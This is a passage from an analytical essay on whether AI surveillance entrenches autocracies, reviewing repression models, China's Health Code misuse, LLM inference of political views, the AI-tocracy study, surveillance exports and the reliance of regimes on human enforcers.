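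Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, built a model of Stalin's terror on similar reasoning. In their model, a revolt succeeds if enemies of the regime make up more than a share θ of the population. Their actual share is α, and the secret police label each person correctly with probability ρ. Bayes' rule gives the share s of real enemies among the people whom the police label as enemies, and from that follows the fraction m of the population that the dictator must kill or imprison to be safe:

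s = ρα / [ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)]

m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)

Suppose 10 percent of the people are enemies and the dictator can tolerate 5 percent. With perfect information, he removes 5 percent of the population. If the police are right 80 percent of the time, only 31 percent of the people they label as enemies are enemies. He then has to remove about 19 percent of the population, nearly twice as many people as there are enemies, and he does so knowing that most of them are harmless. If the police are right 95 percent of the time, he has to remove about 8 percent.

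In this model, better information spares innocent people, but it also makes repression more attractive relative to holding elections, so a dictator with good software would have less reason to democratise.

Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, had very little information and worked to quotas. An order of July 1937 set limits of 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. Regional offices asked for higher limits, and the campaign ended with 767,397 sentences, about half of them executions.

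Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, describes a milder version of the same incentive in China. She told Truex in an interview in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives, even if that means mass internment. The camps in Xinjiang fit her description.

Anastasopoulos and Lian would answer that false alarms also harm the ruler by provoking backlash. This is a fair point, and the simple rule handles it badly because it gives every mistake the same weight, while resentment may well grow faster than the number of victims. But Pan expects a backlash only when the mistakes affect more than a trivial share of the population. If most people notice less street crime and never encounter the political side of the system, she doubts they will oppose it. Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University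 of California, San Diego, added in the same interview that more accurate surveillance may provoke less backlash, which would strengthen the system. On this view, better AI helps the ruler find more opponents while angering fewer bystanders.

### The Health Code and the Henan depositors

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's Health Code app gave each user a green, yellow or red code. People with a red code had to quarantine and could not enter public venues or use transport. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the app as the purest form of threshold control. Authorities set the screening to miss as few infections as possible, so it also sent healthy people into quarantine, often with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal.

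The app's most notorious use was against protesting bank savers whose health was not in question. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, cutting savers off from their money. Savers, some with millions of yuan at stake, travelled from across China to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several told Luo (2022) that their codes had been green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station.

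The official inquiry confirmed the abuse. *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that 1,317 bank customers received red codes, 446 after arriving in Henan and 871 while still outside the province. Two officials on the city's epidemic control team gave the order and had two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carry it out. One of the two who gave the order, also a senior member of the Communist Party committee that oversees law enforcement, lost his posts. The other was demoted, and the three who carried out the order received demerits.

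Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*, adds that police removed depositors from the city and sent them home. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou again that July, and the protest ended in violence.

Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the case to show that officials could easily change the code for political convenience. They are right, but the case is weak evidence about prediction errors, because officials made the change themselves and no software had predicted anything. The officials started with a list of people who had just lost access to their savings, a group in which would-be protesters were common. If one in ten of 1,300 such people planned to protest, a test with 99 percent accuracy would flag about 129 protesters and only 12 others. The officials used no test and blocked people simply for being on the list. A state that can narrow its search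 this way mostly avoids the false alarms that come from looking for rare events.

The inquiry did punish five people for a false alarm, but it happened only because depositors complained online and to journalists. The punishments seem to have been a weak deterrent. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that three weeks later more depositors found their codes had turned red, and many said theirs turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

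Anastasopoulos and Lian also link the Health Code to the White Paper protests of November 2022, after which Beijing abruptly dropped most of its COVID controls while police detained some of the protesters. They call such swings "threshold whiplash". But the protests are only loosely connected to false alarms, because much of the anger was about lockdowns that confined whole neighbourhoods, and a more accurate code would not have helped people whom the policy meant to confine.

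### What rulers cannot see

Better software does less about the other two problems that Anastasopoulos and Lian raise. One is that people change their behaviour once they know what the state is looking for, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss this year's. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Protesters in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks, and other people leave their phones at home.

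Evasion has drawbacks for dissidents too. An organiser who avoids phones and speaks only to trusted friends will recruit slowly, and hiding can look suspicious, as it did in Xinjiang when a phone went "off-grid". Roberts thinks evasion also gives the state a reason to watch people more closely, which leads to more evasion.

The other problem is that officials supply much of the data. Local officials have a reason to hide protests if their careers depend on stability, and to invent threats if their superiors demand vigilance. A model trained on these records will reproduce their distortions in scores that look precise. Roberts thinks a ruler might gain from replacing informants with machines, which have no careers to protect. The size of that gain probably depends on the kind of information, since a mayor would find it hard to falsify a live camera feed of a crowd but easy to falsify a report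 on the local mood.

Fear distorts the data further. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing views one does not privately hold. If all of a ruler's subjects do this, he sees near-unanimous support and cannot tell how much of it is real. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance makes this worse through a "panopticon bluff", in which people who believe the state sees everything censor themselves far beyond what it could actually monitor. The ruler gets obedience with less monitoring, but he learns less about his subjects, and their fear may vanish if the system fails in public.

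*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) applies this to policy. It argues that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*. Part of the argument is that autocracies are worse at correcting errors. If a hiring algorithm in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, its members can protest and may win redress. In an autocracy, leaders may not notice the same bias and so have no reason to fix it. According to the essay's subtitle, AI also makes dictators "more dangerous", so these failures should not reassure other countries.

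*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* reaches a related conclusion with a model that does not involve AI. In the model, repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but gives him more to lose later, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes worse decisions.

These arguments are convincing about bad policy but less so about regime safety, because a ruler can be quite wrong about what his people want and still arrest everyone who tries to organise them.

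### Reading disloyalty in ordinary conversation

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects much more from the technology. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and "generate a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who had never said so. It could also detect "pockets of disloyalty" as they formed, so the state could crush them early. He presents this as a plausible future, not as something any existing system does.

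Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested a modest version of the idea. They took about 2,000 Reddit users whose activity in two partisan forums revealed which American party they favoured, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, guess each person's party from their posts on non-political subjects elsewhere on the site. They scored the guesses with F1, which reflects both false alarms and misses. Random guessing would score 0.5. Using a person's comments in a single forum, the model scored 0.61. When the researchers combined the guesses about each person and kept only the most confident ones, the score rose to 0.80. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org. Useful clues included mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift.

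So ordinary talk reveals political opinions, at least among Americans who are fairly open about them. But the two parties were equally common in the test. A score of 0.80 means, very roughly, that the model classified 80 percent of each group correctly. With the same error rates, a search for ten threats in a million people would find eight and wrongly flag about 200,000 other people.

The result is very different if the model predicts who disagrees with the government rather than who will act. Suppose 30 percent of the million disagree. The same model would list 380,000 people, of whom 240,000 did disagree. Amodei is describing a list of this kind, while Anastasopoulos and Lian are mostly describing a search for the few who will act. A government could use the longer list to deny people jobs, loans or train tickets automatically, but it would still not know whom to arrest before a protest.

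Conversations with chatbots may be a richer source than forum posts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5 percent of user messages in a set of 1.24 million. But its model mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons, and it correctly identified nobody over 45. Because such errors are concentrated in particular groups, a second check by a similar model would probably repeat many of them.

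To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test whether software can predict acts rather than opinions, in a population where those acts are as rare as they are in reality, among people who know the state is watching and have reason to hide. They would record the predictions in advance and measure the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate was below 1 in 100,000, they would have to run the software on about 300,000 harmless people without a single false alarm. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues attempted a test like this.

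Even a security service would struggle to run such a test on its own system. Once police detain a flagged person, nobody can find out whether that person would have acted. To measure its errors, the service would have to leave some flagged people alone and wait to see what they did.

Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as leaked records of alerts and their outcomes, or whom the police detain before a protest. Most of the people detained preventively in Moscow seem to have been on official lists already. If police began to detain large numbers of people with no record of activism and no ties to activists, and independent evidence showed that many of them had been planning to organise, that would strongly support Amodei's view.

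## Measured effects of surveillance on protest, innovation and exports

A security service can hardly test its own predictions, but outsiders can run a cruder test by checking whether places whose police buy surveillance software have less protest afterwards. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried this for China in *AI-tocracy*. They concluded that facial recognition suppresses unrest and that police orders for it make China's AI companies more productive. The first finding would support premise 1, and the second would support premises 3 and 4, since a regime that strengthened its AI industry by repressing people might stay ahead indefinitely.

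### Unrest, police contracts and software

The study combines three sets of records. Its data on unrest come from GDELT, a database of events extracted by machine from news articles around the world. GDELT lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

To measure purchases, the economists matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

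The measure of innovation was the number of software products each company registered with the industry ministry. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer, with about 72 percent accuracy.

The study compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter, and found that police bought facial recognition software in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), its security agencies' purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. These purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose even more after it.

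A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This is better evidence that AI saves labour than anything from Xinjiang, where the system needed 200,000 extra officials.

### Why the economists used the weather

The economists say that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of police AI on unrest, for two reasons. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so prefectures with a lot of it might have more protests than those with little, even if it worked well. Unrest in one quarter also tends to continue into the next.

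The researchers needed something that affects the risk of protest but that police do not choose, so they used the weather. A storm may keep people at home, while extreme conditions may cause hardship and anger. They started with 18 measurements, including rainfall, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, and was informative mainly on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. This makes sense if weather affects whether people who are already angry go out to protest.

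The next step was to see whether weather that favours protest has a smaller effect where police have more AI. In simplified form, the equation is:

unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(A × W) + adjustments

A is the stock of police AI contracts up to the previous quarter, and W is the unrest that the weather predicts. The adjustments remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affect the whole country in a given quarter. Unrest, A and W are measured in standard deviations from their averages. β₂ is the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI. If β₃ is negative, more AI weakens that effect.

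W is close to random because it depends on the weather, but A is not. A government that buys a lot of police AI may also be richer, better run or harsher, and any of these could explain why it has less unrest. As a placebo test, the economists ran the same equation with other quantities in place of A, including AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. If capable governments simply have less unrest, AI in hospitals should also appear to reduce it.

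### How large the effect is

| Quantity that rises by one standard deviation | Effect of protest-friendly weather (β₂) | Change in that effect (β₃) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.918 | −0.227 | 25% |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 62% |
| AI bought by non-police bodies | 0.938 | −0.044 | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | 1%, not distinguishable from zero |

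Police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. Adjusting for local income, population and government revenue raises the estimate to 28 percent, with a wide 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 54 percent. Cameras without the software had no measurable effect. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja said the result suggests that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest".

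The placebo result is less reassuring than it looks, because the gap of 0.18 between the police and non-police estimates could be due to chance. It is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two estimates are independent. A government that buys police AI may also recruit informers or threaten organisers, which would not appear in a contract database. The economists did adjust for police hiring, which barely changed the result.

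The 25 percent figure is a fall in the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not in protest overall. In average weather, one more standard deviation of police AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter in a prefecture that averages 2.4. With the full set of adjustments, even that small difference is indistinguishable from zero. These figures probably understate the software's effect, since police buy it where they expect trouble. Still, the study is much better evidence that police AI dampens surges of unrest than that it lowers the usual level.

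All of this relies on news reports from a country where the state controls the press. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that counts based on Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, are similar. They also found the same pattern for protests, demands and threats separately, although censors presumably treat these differently. This is a reasonable defence, but police forces with new software may also have put more pressure on local reporters, so that protests continued but went unreported. The counts are also very uneven, with a standard deviation of 18.5 against an average of 2.4, so a small number of prefectures must account for much of the recorded unrest.

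The economists do not read their findings as "indicating that China's political stability is primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)".

### From police contracts to better software

To measure the contracts' effect on companies, the economists looked at those awarded by security agencies in prefectures where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, although they infer the motive from the timing. Two years after its first such contract, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Before the contract, the winners' software output had followed the same trend as other companies' output.

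Winning a police contract in a tense city may also bring political connections, so the economists compared the winners with companies that won non-police contracts in equally restless places. The police contractors still released 9.8 more products. After the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0, with a margin of error that includes zero. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings. When they used weather instead of recorded unrest to identify restless places, the difference was 4.1 to 7.5 products and more clearly above zero.

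Companies with politically motivated contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those with non-police contracts, which the economists describe as a tripling. This estimate is a weak basis for forecasting Chinese exports because it rests on very few cases. The economists found only 176 export deals among the 7,837 companies, and about 1 percent of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimated gain is larger than that share, probably because the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups may account for much of the gain.

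They attribute the extra output mainly to data. A company improves facial recognition by training it on faces, and the police have video of millions of people that no private company could collect. The footage can be reused, and what a company learns from it can also improve products for shops or offices. An autocracy that watches its people closely would therefore subsidise its AI industry, even if it didn't intend to.

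In earlier work, three of the four economists had found that companies with access to government data through contracts produced more commercial software. *AI-tocracy* found that police contractors also released more tools for storing and managing large amounts of data. This suggests that the police were sharing data with them, since they would need such tools to handle it. The study also cites a NIST ranking in which Chinese companies held the top four places for accuracy in facial recognition.

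The state-data argument is a more precise version of Harari's claim that states which ignore privacy will get better algorithms, and it has better evidence. But it applies mainly to data that only a state can collect. Language models learn largely from text, which American companies can gather from the internet without a police contract. China's censorship even puts its own developers at a disadvantage, because it leaves fewer examples of dissent for a model to learn from. Democracies can also stimulate innovation through government contracts, and the economists mention American military research and Israel's technology sector. The argument therefore supports premise 3 for facial recognition, and perhaps for other kinds of camera surveillance, but not for AI in general.

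The economists combine the two halves of the study into a feedback loop. Unrest leads police to buy AI, and the contracts give companies money and data, which they use to develop better software. That software strengthens the regime, which keeps buying. The economists use the term "AI-tocracy" for a stable arrangement in which the regime and the industry sustain each other.

The study measured how purchases affected unrest and software output, but not whether the newer software suppressed unrest better than the older software had. The loop can strengthen itself only if it did. If unrest prompts the purchases and the software reduces unrest, each success should also reduce demand for the next round, unless officials keep buying out of habit or fear. The study is good evidence that repression and innovation can coexist, which many economists had doubted, but it does not show the growing or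 at least lasting advantage that premise 4 requires.

### Why recorded protest rose anyway

The best-known recent count of protest in China shows it rising, at least until 2026, which is the opposite of what we would expect if surveillance suppressed protest. The count comes from the China Dissent Monitor, which the American organisation Freedom House has run since June 2022 to log protests, strikes and other acts of dissent. It recorded 668 events from June to September 2022, according to The Washington Times (2022). It recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, 44 percent more than the year before.

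In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) use this rise to argue that surveillance has not delivered the promised control. Their evidence is not independent of the Monitor, because one of the six writers, Kevin Slaten, leads the Monitor's research.

Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reported 948 for July to September, down 33 percent from a year earlier. Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. On 12 February China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin,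 the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half.

The rise in 2025 deserves the same caution. According to Tibetan Review, the Monitor finds most of its cases by searching Chinese social media, and Slaten says real protests far outnumber the ones it records. Better search software or more relaxed censors would raise the count even if the number of protests stayed the same.

A simple formula shows how surveillance can work while recorded protest rises. Let G be the number of protests that people would hold without surveillance, s the share that surveillance prevents, and v the share of the rest that observers manage to record. The recorded number is then

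R = G × (1 − s) × v

Suppose an economic slump raises G by 60 percent, while better surveillance cuts the share of protests that go ahead by a tenth. If v stays the same, R rises by 44 percent (1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44), as it did in 2025, even though surveillance has become more effective. If instead real protest rises by 10 percent and censors halve v, R falls by 45 percent, as it did in the spring of 2026. These inputs are invented, but they show that a national count cannot be used to tell whether the cameras work. Beraja and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing prefectures in the same quarter, which cancels out any nationwide rise in anger, so their finding can be correct even if the Monitor's rising counts are too.

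In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36 percent of protests in China, workers 24 percent and rural residents 18 percent. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* attributes many recent protests to unpaid wages, unfinished housing and land confiscation. Facial recognition is most dangerous to people who need to stay anonymous, and most of these protesters don't need to. In October 2026, nine construction workers in the southern city of Shantou climbed onto the roof of a residential building to demand their wages. Their employer already knew who they were, and they wanted officials to notice them.

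Surveillance may therefore reduce organised political opposition while doing little about economic disputes, and some statistical evidence supports this. Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to win everyone's goodwill. If so, surveillance could leave a country with fewer organisers but more grievances, and the number of protests could rise or fall.

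Some local disputes grow too fast for lists of known dissidents to be much use. In June 2026 residents of Chongqing, in south-west China, gathered outside the home of a man who had allegedly adopted cats and dogs to torture them. Police detained some of them on the first day, which brought out more people, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or an animal drew hundreds of people into the street. In August 2025 thousands protested in Jiangyou, in Sichuan, over the official response to the bullying of a teenage girl, and some chanted "give us back democracy".

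The White Paper protests of November 2022 were a much greater challenge. Anger at the COVID lockdowns had been building for months when a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to several cities. Carrozza and colleagues point out that some demonstrators directly criticised the central leadership and the political system. The lockdowns had given strangers across the country the same grievance at the same time, so they needed little of the advance organisation that surveillance is best at detecting.

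The protests are strong evidence that the system could not prevent nationwide dissent. They are weaker evidence about whether it keeps the regime safe, because the government gave way on the lockdowns and stayed in power.

Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that surveillance may cause some of the discontent. People who know that the state is watching them and deleting their posts may trust it less, and research links low trust to protest. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much China's cameras have reduced trust in the government, and Jennifer Pan's view that most people welcome lower street crime suggests the opposite effect.

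### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

For the 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography, then searched the websites and news coverage of thousands of companies. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

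The study's main finding is that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, but only relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robotics. The average strong democracy made 18.2 deals, compared with 8.5 for the average country in the other group. Strong democracies tend to be richer, however, and once the economists adjust for the size of the economies and the distance between them, the two groups are about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given supplier. The relative difference arises because weak democracies and autocracies buy less of the other technology.

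After similar adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. Its exports of other advanced technology did not favour these less democratic buyers, and neither did American sales of surveillance AI. Chinese foreign aid does not explain the pattern. The economists mention other possible reasons, including price, hidden subsidies and products Chinese companies had already developed to control unrest at home, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

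Autocracies and weak democracies appear to buy Chinese surveillance AI as part of a broader effort to hold on to power. When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that same year, but no more likely in the years before or after. Strong democracies did not buy more of it in years of unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in those years. Police forces inside China responded to unrest in much the same way.

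The economists then studied elections with an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. They compared its level in 2005 to 2007, before most of the deals, with its level around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, buying one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest was associated with a 0.56-point fall in the index. That is most of the 0.7-point gap between the average country in this group and the average strong democracy.

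Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the software caused the decline. A ruler who wants to stay in office might buy cameras, jail opponents and rig the vote in the same year, and would probably jail opponents and rig the vote even without the cameras. The researchers found no clear decline among strong democracies that bought the same Chinese products.

They also report that 5 of the 23 less democratic countries with below-median purchases during unrest later became consolidated democracies, compared with 1 of the 21 with above-median purchases. With so few transitions, the difference could be due to chance. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the above-median buyers would have had at most one about 11 percent of the time.

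### American suppliers

When autocracies and weak democracies bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, the elections index fell by a similar amount, 0.67 points, but the margin of error is wider and includes zero. If the decline is real, the kind of government that buys the software matters more than the country that sells it.

Of the 23 American companies in the data, only three had published limits on such sales. IBM restricted them by type of regime, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments and Google stopped selling to governments. Microsoft's policy was the earliest, dating from 2018. American sales already favoured strong democracies before then, if anything more than afterwards, so these policies cannot explain why China sells more to autocracies.

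American companies might keep embarrassing deals quiet. The economists doubt that this distorts the results much, because one American company announced a deal with Kuwait in a press release, and the comparison between China and other exporters changes very little when they exclude the United States.

These figures bear on premise 5 because they suggest limits to what a democratic lead in surveillance AI could achieve. American companies could refuse more sales, but governments facing protests already have a willing supplier in China. The data end in 2021, before language models and open-weight releases spread and gave buyers more choice.

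### Aspiring and established autocrats

Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI surveillance tools help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, a distinction missing from Premise 3. China built its surveillance system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, so AI added less than outsiders assume. A government without such a network can now buy much of the equipment as a package, often labelled "safe city". Carrozza and colleagues mention interest from Myanmar's military junta, but also from the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia.

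The export study partly fits this argument, since it finds that less democratic countries buy Chinese surveillance AI when they face unrest and that their elections tend to get worse. But it groups weak democracies with autocracies, so it cannot show which gain more. A direct test would follow the two separately and compare buyers with similar countries that had as much unrest but did not buy the technology.

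Carrozza and colleagues are more convincing about how long surveillance systems will stay in place. Once a government has connected facial recognition to a national identity database, its successors will find the system hard to remove, whether or not they are democrats. This gives premise 4 some support that does not depend on any one ruler staying in power.

However, their own account of China is the best reason to doubt that buying surveillance technology is a shortcut to control. If Beijing's control depends on a dense network of people who knock on doors, a government that buys only the cameras still lacks that network, which is harder to get. Moscow could manage with a smaller one because its police were already in the metro stations. A new autocrat who installs the same software still needs officers who will act on its alerts.

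## Whether machines can replace police and soldiers

Officers who receive an alert can also ignore it. Iran's monarchy collapsed on 11 February 1979, the day its army declared itself neutral. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers shot at protesters at first, but then changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest that day. In August 1991 a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. Officers can remove a ruler even without a protest. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview for the Human Rights Foundation that coups were the most common way for autocrats to lose power from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s.

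A few refusals are not enough to bring down a regime. General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but other commanders obeyed and the regime survived. If 100 units each had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that most of them would refuse would be less than one in 10,000. Regimes fall because soldiers influence one another. Those who see others holding their fire conclude that they can safely do the same.

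Such doubts would not stop a machine. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI will concentrate coercive power because it improves surveillance and automates violence. But AI would free a ruler from depending on his enforcers only if it could identify dissenters, let him reach them, use force on those who resist, and leave him in control of whoever runs the machines. If it did all four, premise 4 would be much stronger, because dictatorships would no longer end in the usual ways.

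### Surveillance without enforcement

States can already identify suspects fairly well when they have footage. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee said in July 2026 that its software could process terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. But Jason Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that "seeing is not enforcing." Authoritarian rulers still rely on coercion, he argues, and the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

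Dragu and Lupu (2021) reached a gloomier conclusion with an earlier model, finding that innovation can strengthen authoritarian control on balance and lead to more abuses. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* uses game theory to study preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can mobilise. In the model, technology helps people organise but also helps the state stop them.

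A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Let m be the chance that an opposition group would mobilise if left alone, r the share of such attempts the ruler prevents, L his loss from a protest, and c a measure of how costly prevention is. Suppose each further increase in r costs more than the last, so that his total expected loss is

m(1 − r)L + cr²/2

The ruler minimises this by choosing r = mL/c, up to a maximum of 1. If L and c are equal, better tools for organising that raise m from 0.6 to 0.8 lower the chance of a protest from 24 to 16 percent, because the ruler responds with more repression. Cheaper prevention also helps him. If m is 0.4 and L and c start out equal, halving c cuts the chance of a protest from 24 to 8 percent.

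Lian's objection is about what makes up c, the regime's cost of repression. If half of c goes to finding people and half to detaining them, free surveillance software would halve it. If detaining them accounts for nine-tenths, the same software would lower the chance of a protest only from 24 to about 22 percent. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and which one matters more depends on how much of c is the cost of getting people to carry out the repression.

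Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, also warn against judging a technology by its early users, because activists may learn to use a tool first but governments can later put far more resources into it. This may apply to AI. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, think AI gives rulers scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organise and expose corruption.

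### Iran's cameras and its armed men

Iran has used both remote enforcement and mass shootings. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and months of protest followed. The government then relied more on technology to enforce the dress code. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a car carrying an unveiled woman. Users entered the number plate, place and time, and the system texted the owner a threat to impound the car. The mission also described drones watching for unveiled women and facial recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university.

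Sending warnings took Iran's police little effort, but they still needed officers to enforce them. In June 2023, two months after police began a camera campaign against unveiled women, their spokesman said they had sent almost a million warning texts and confiscated about 2,000 cars, or about one car for every 500 texts. Warnings can work without a confiscation if people believe the threat, but many women in Tehran evidently did not and kept appearing in public without a headscarf. In December 2024 the government put a harsher dress-code law on hold.

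Protests over the collapse of the currency began on 28 December 2025 and soon turned against the regime. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January. Security forces then killed thousands of protesters in two days, according to إلفيس (2026), in *بعد ستة أشهر*, a newsletter from the Arabic-language outlet Alhurra.

Estimates of the number killed differ more than tenfold. The Iranian government put the number at 3,117 in January, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a monitoring group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000. In July, Novak (2026) still called the number uncertain in *Six Months After Iran’s January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*, an article on an opposition news site. The government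 had a motive to undercount, and its enemies had a motive to exaggerate. HRANA's figure is probably too low, because a group that confirms deaths one at a time during an internet shutdown will miss many.

Arrests and trials continued for months. In September, Iran's police chief said that 6,000 people had been arrested so far over the protests, and accused them of helping hostile countries (The Express Tribune, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). Five detainees in the north-eastern city of Mashhad and nearby Shandiz had received death sentences or were at risk of them, according to Heidarkhani's *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (2026). There is no public figure for how many of the 6,000 the cameras helped to find.

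The uprising supports Lian's claim that surveillance could not replace coercion. Cameras, apps and drones did not prevent it, and the state had to send armed men. It is also a reason not to assume that dependence on enforcers will eventually bring a regime down. The Shah's army stopped fighting for him in 1979, but in 2026 enough of the Islamic Republic's forces obeyed for the regime to survive the protests without using robots to replace them.

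### What machines can do today

Some penalties need no officer at the scene. China's courts can stop people on a debtors' blacklist from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Under a 2023 Russian law, a man who ignores a draft summons can lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney expect such penalties to spread. In a July 2026 essay (listed in Schneier (2026), *Essays*), they describe surveillance systems that would detect littering or jaywalking, link the offence to the person's official record and issue a fine at once.

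Remote penalties work best on people who have something to lose and want to go on living normally. They don't put anyone in a cell or a barracks, so Moscow's police still detain draft-age men in the metro. They also hurt the government when it uses them on a whole population. The economist Rabah Arezki argues in the Journal of Democracy's October 2026 issue that rulers cannot switch off digital payments without ruining their own economies. An internet shutdown also damages the economy, and it stops the online conversations that the government monitors with surveillance software.

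Police robots can do much less than a police officer. Lawfare describes robot dogs that can open doors, which police have used in New York, Los Angeles and several other American cities, and a 400-pound cone-shaped patrol robot with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones. Semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage of development, according to Lawfare. New York tried the patrol robot in the Times Square subway station with an officer accompanying it, and retired it within months.

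Some security forces have already deployed remote-controlled weapons. In 2022 the Israeli army installed turrets in the West Bank that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracked targets, but soldiers decided when to shoot. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones onto protesting farmers. People operated the weapons in both cases, so they could still refuse to use them.

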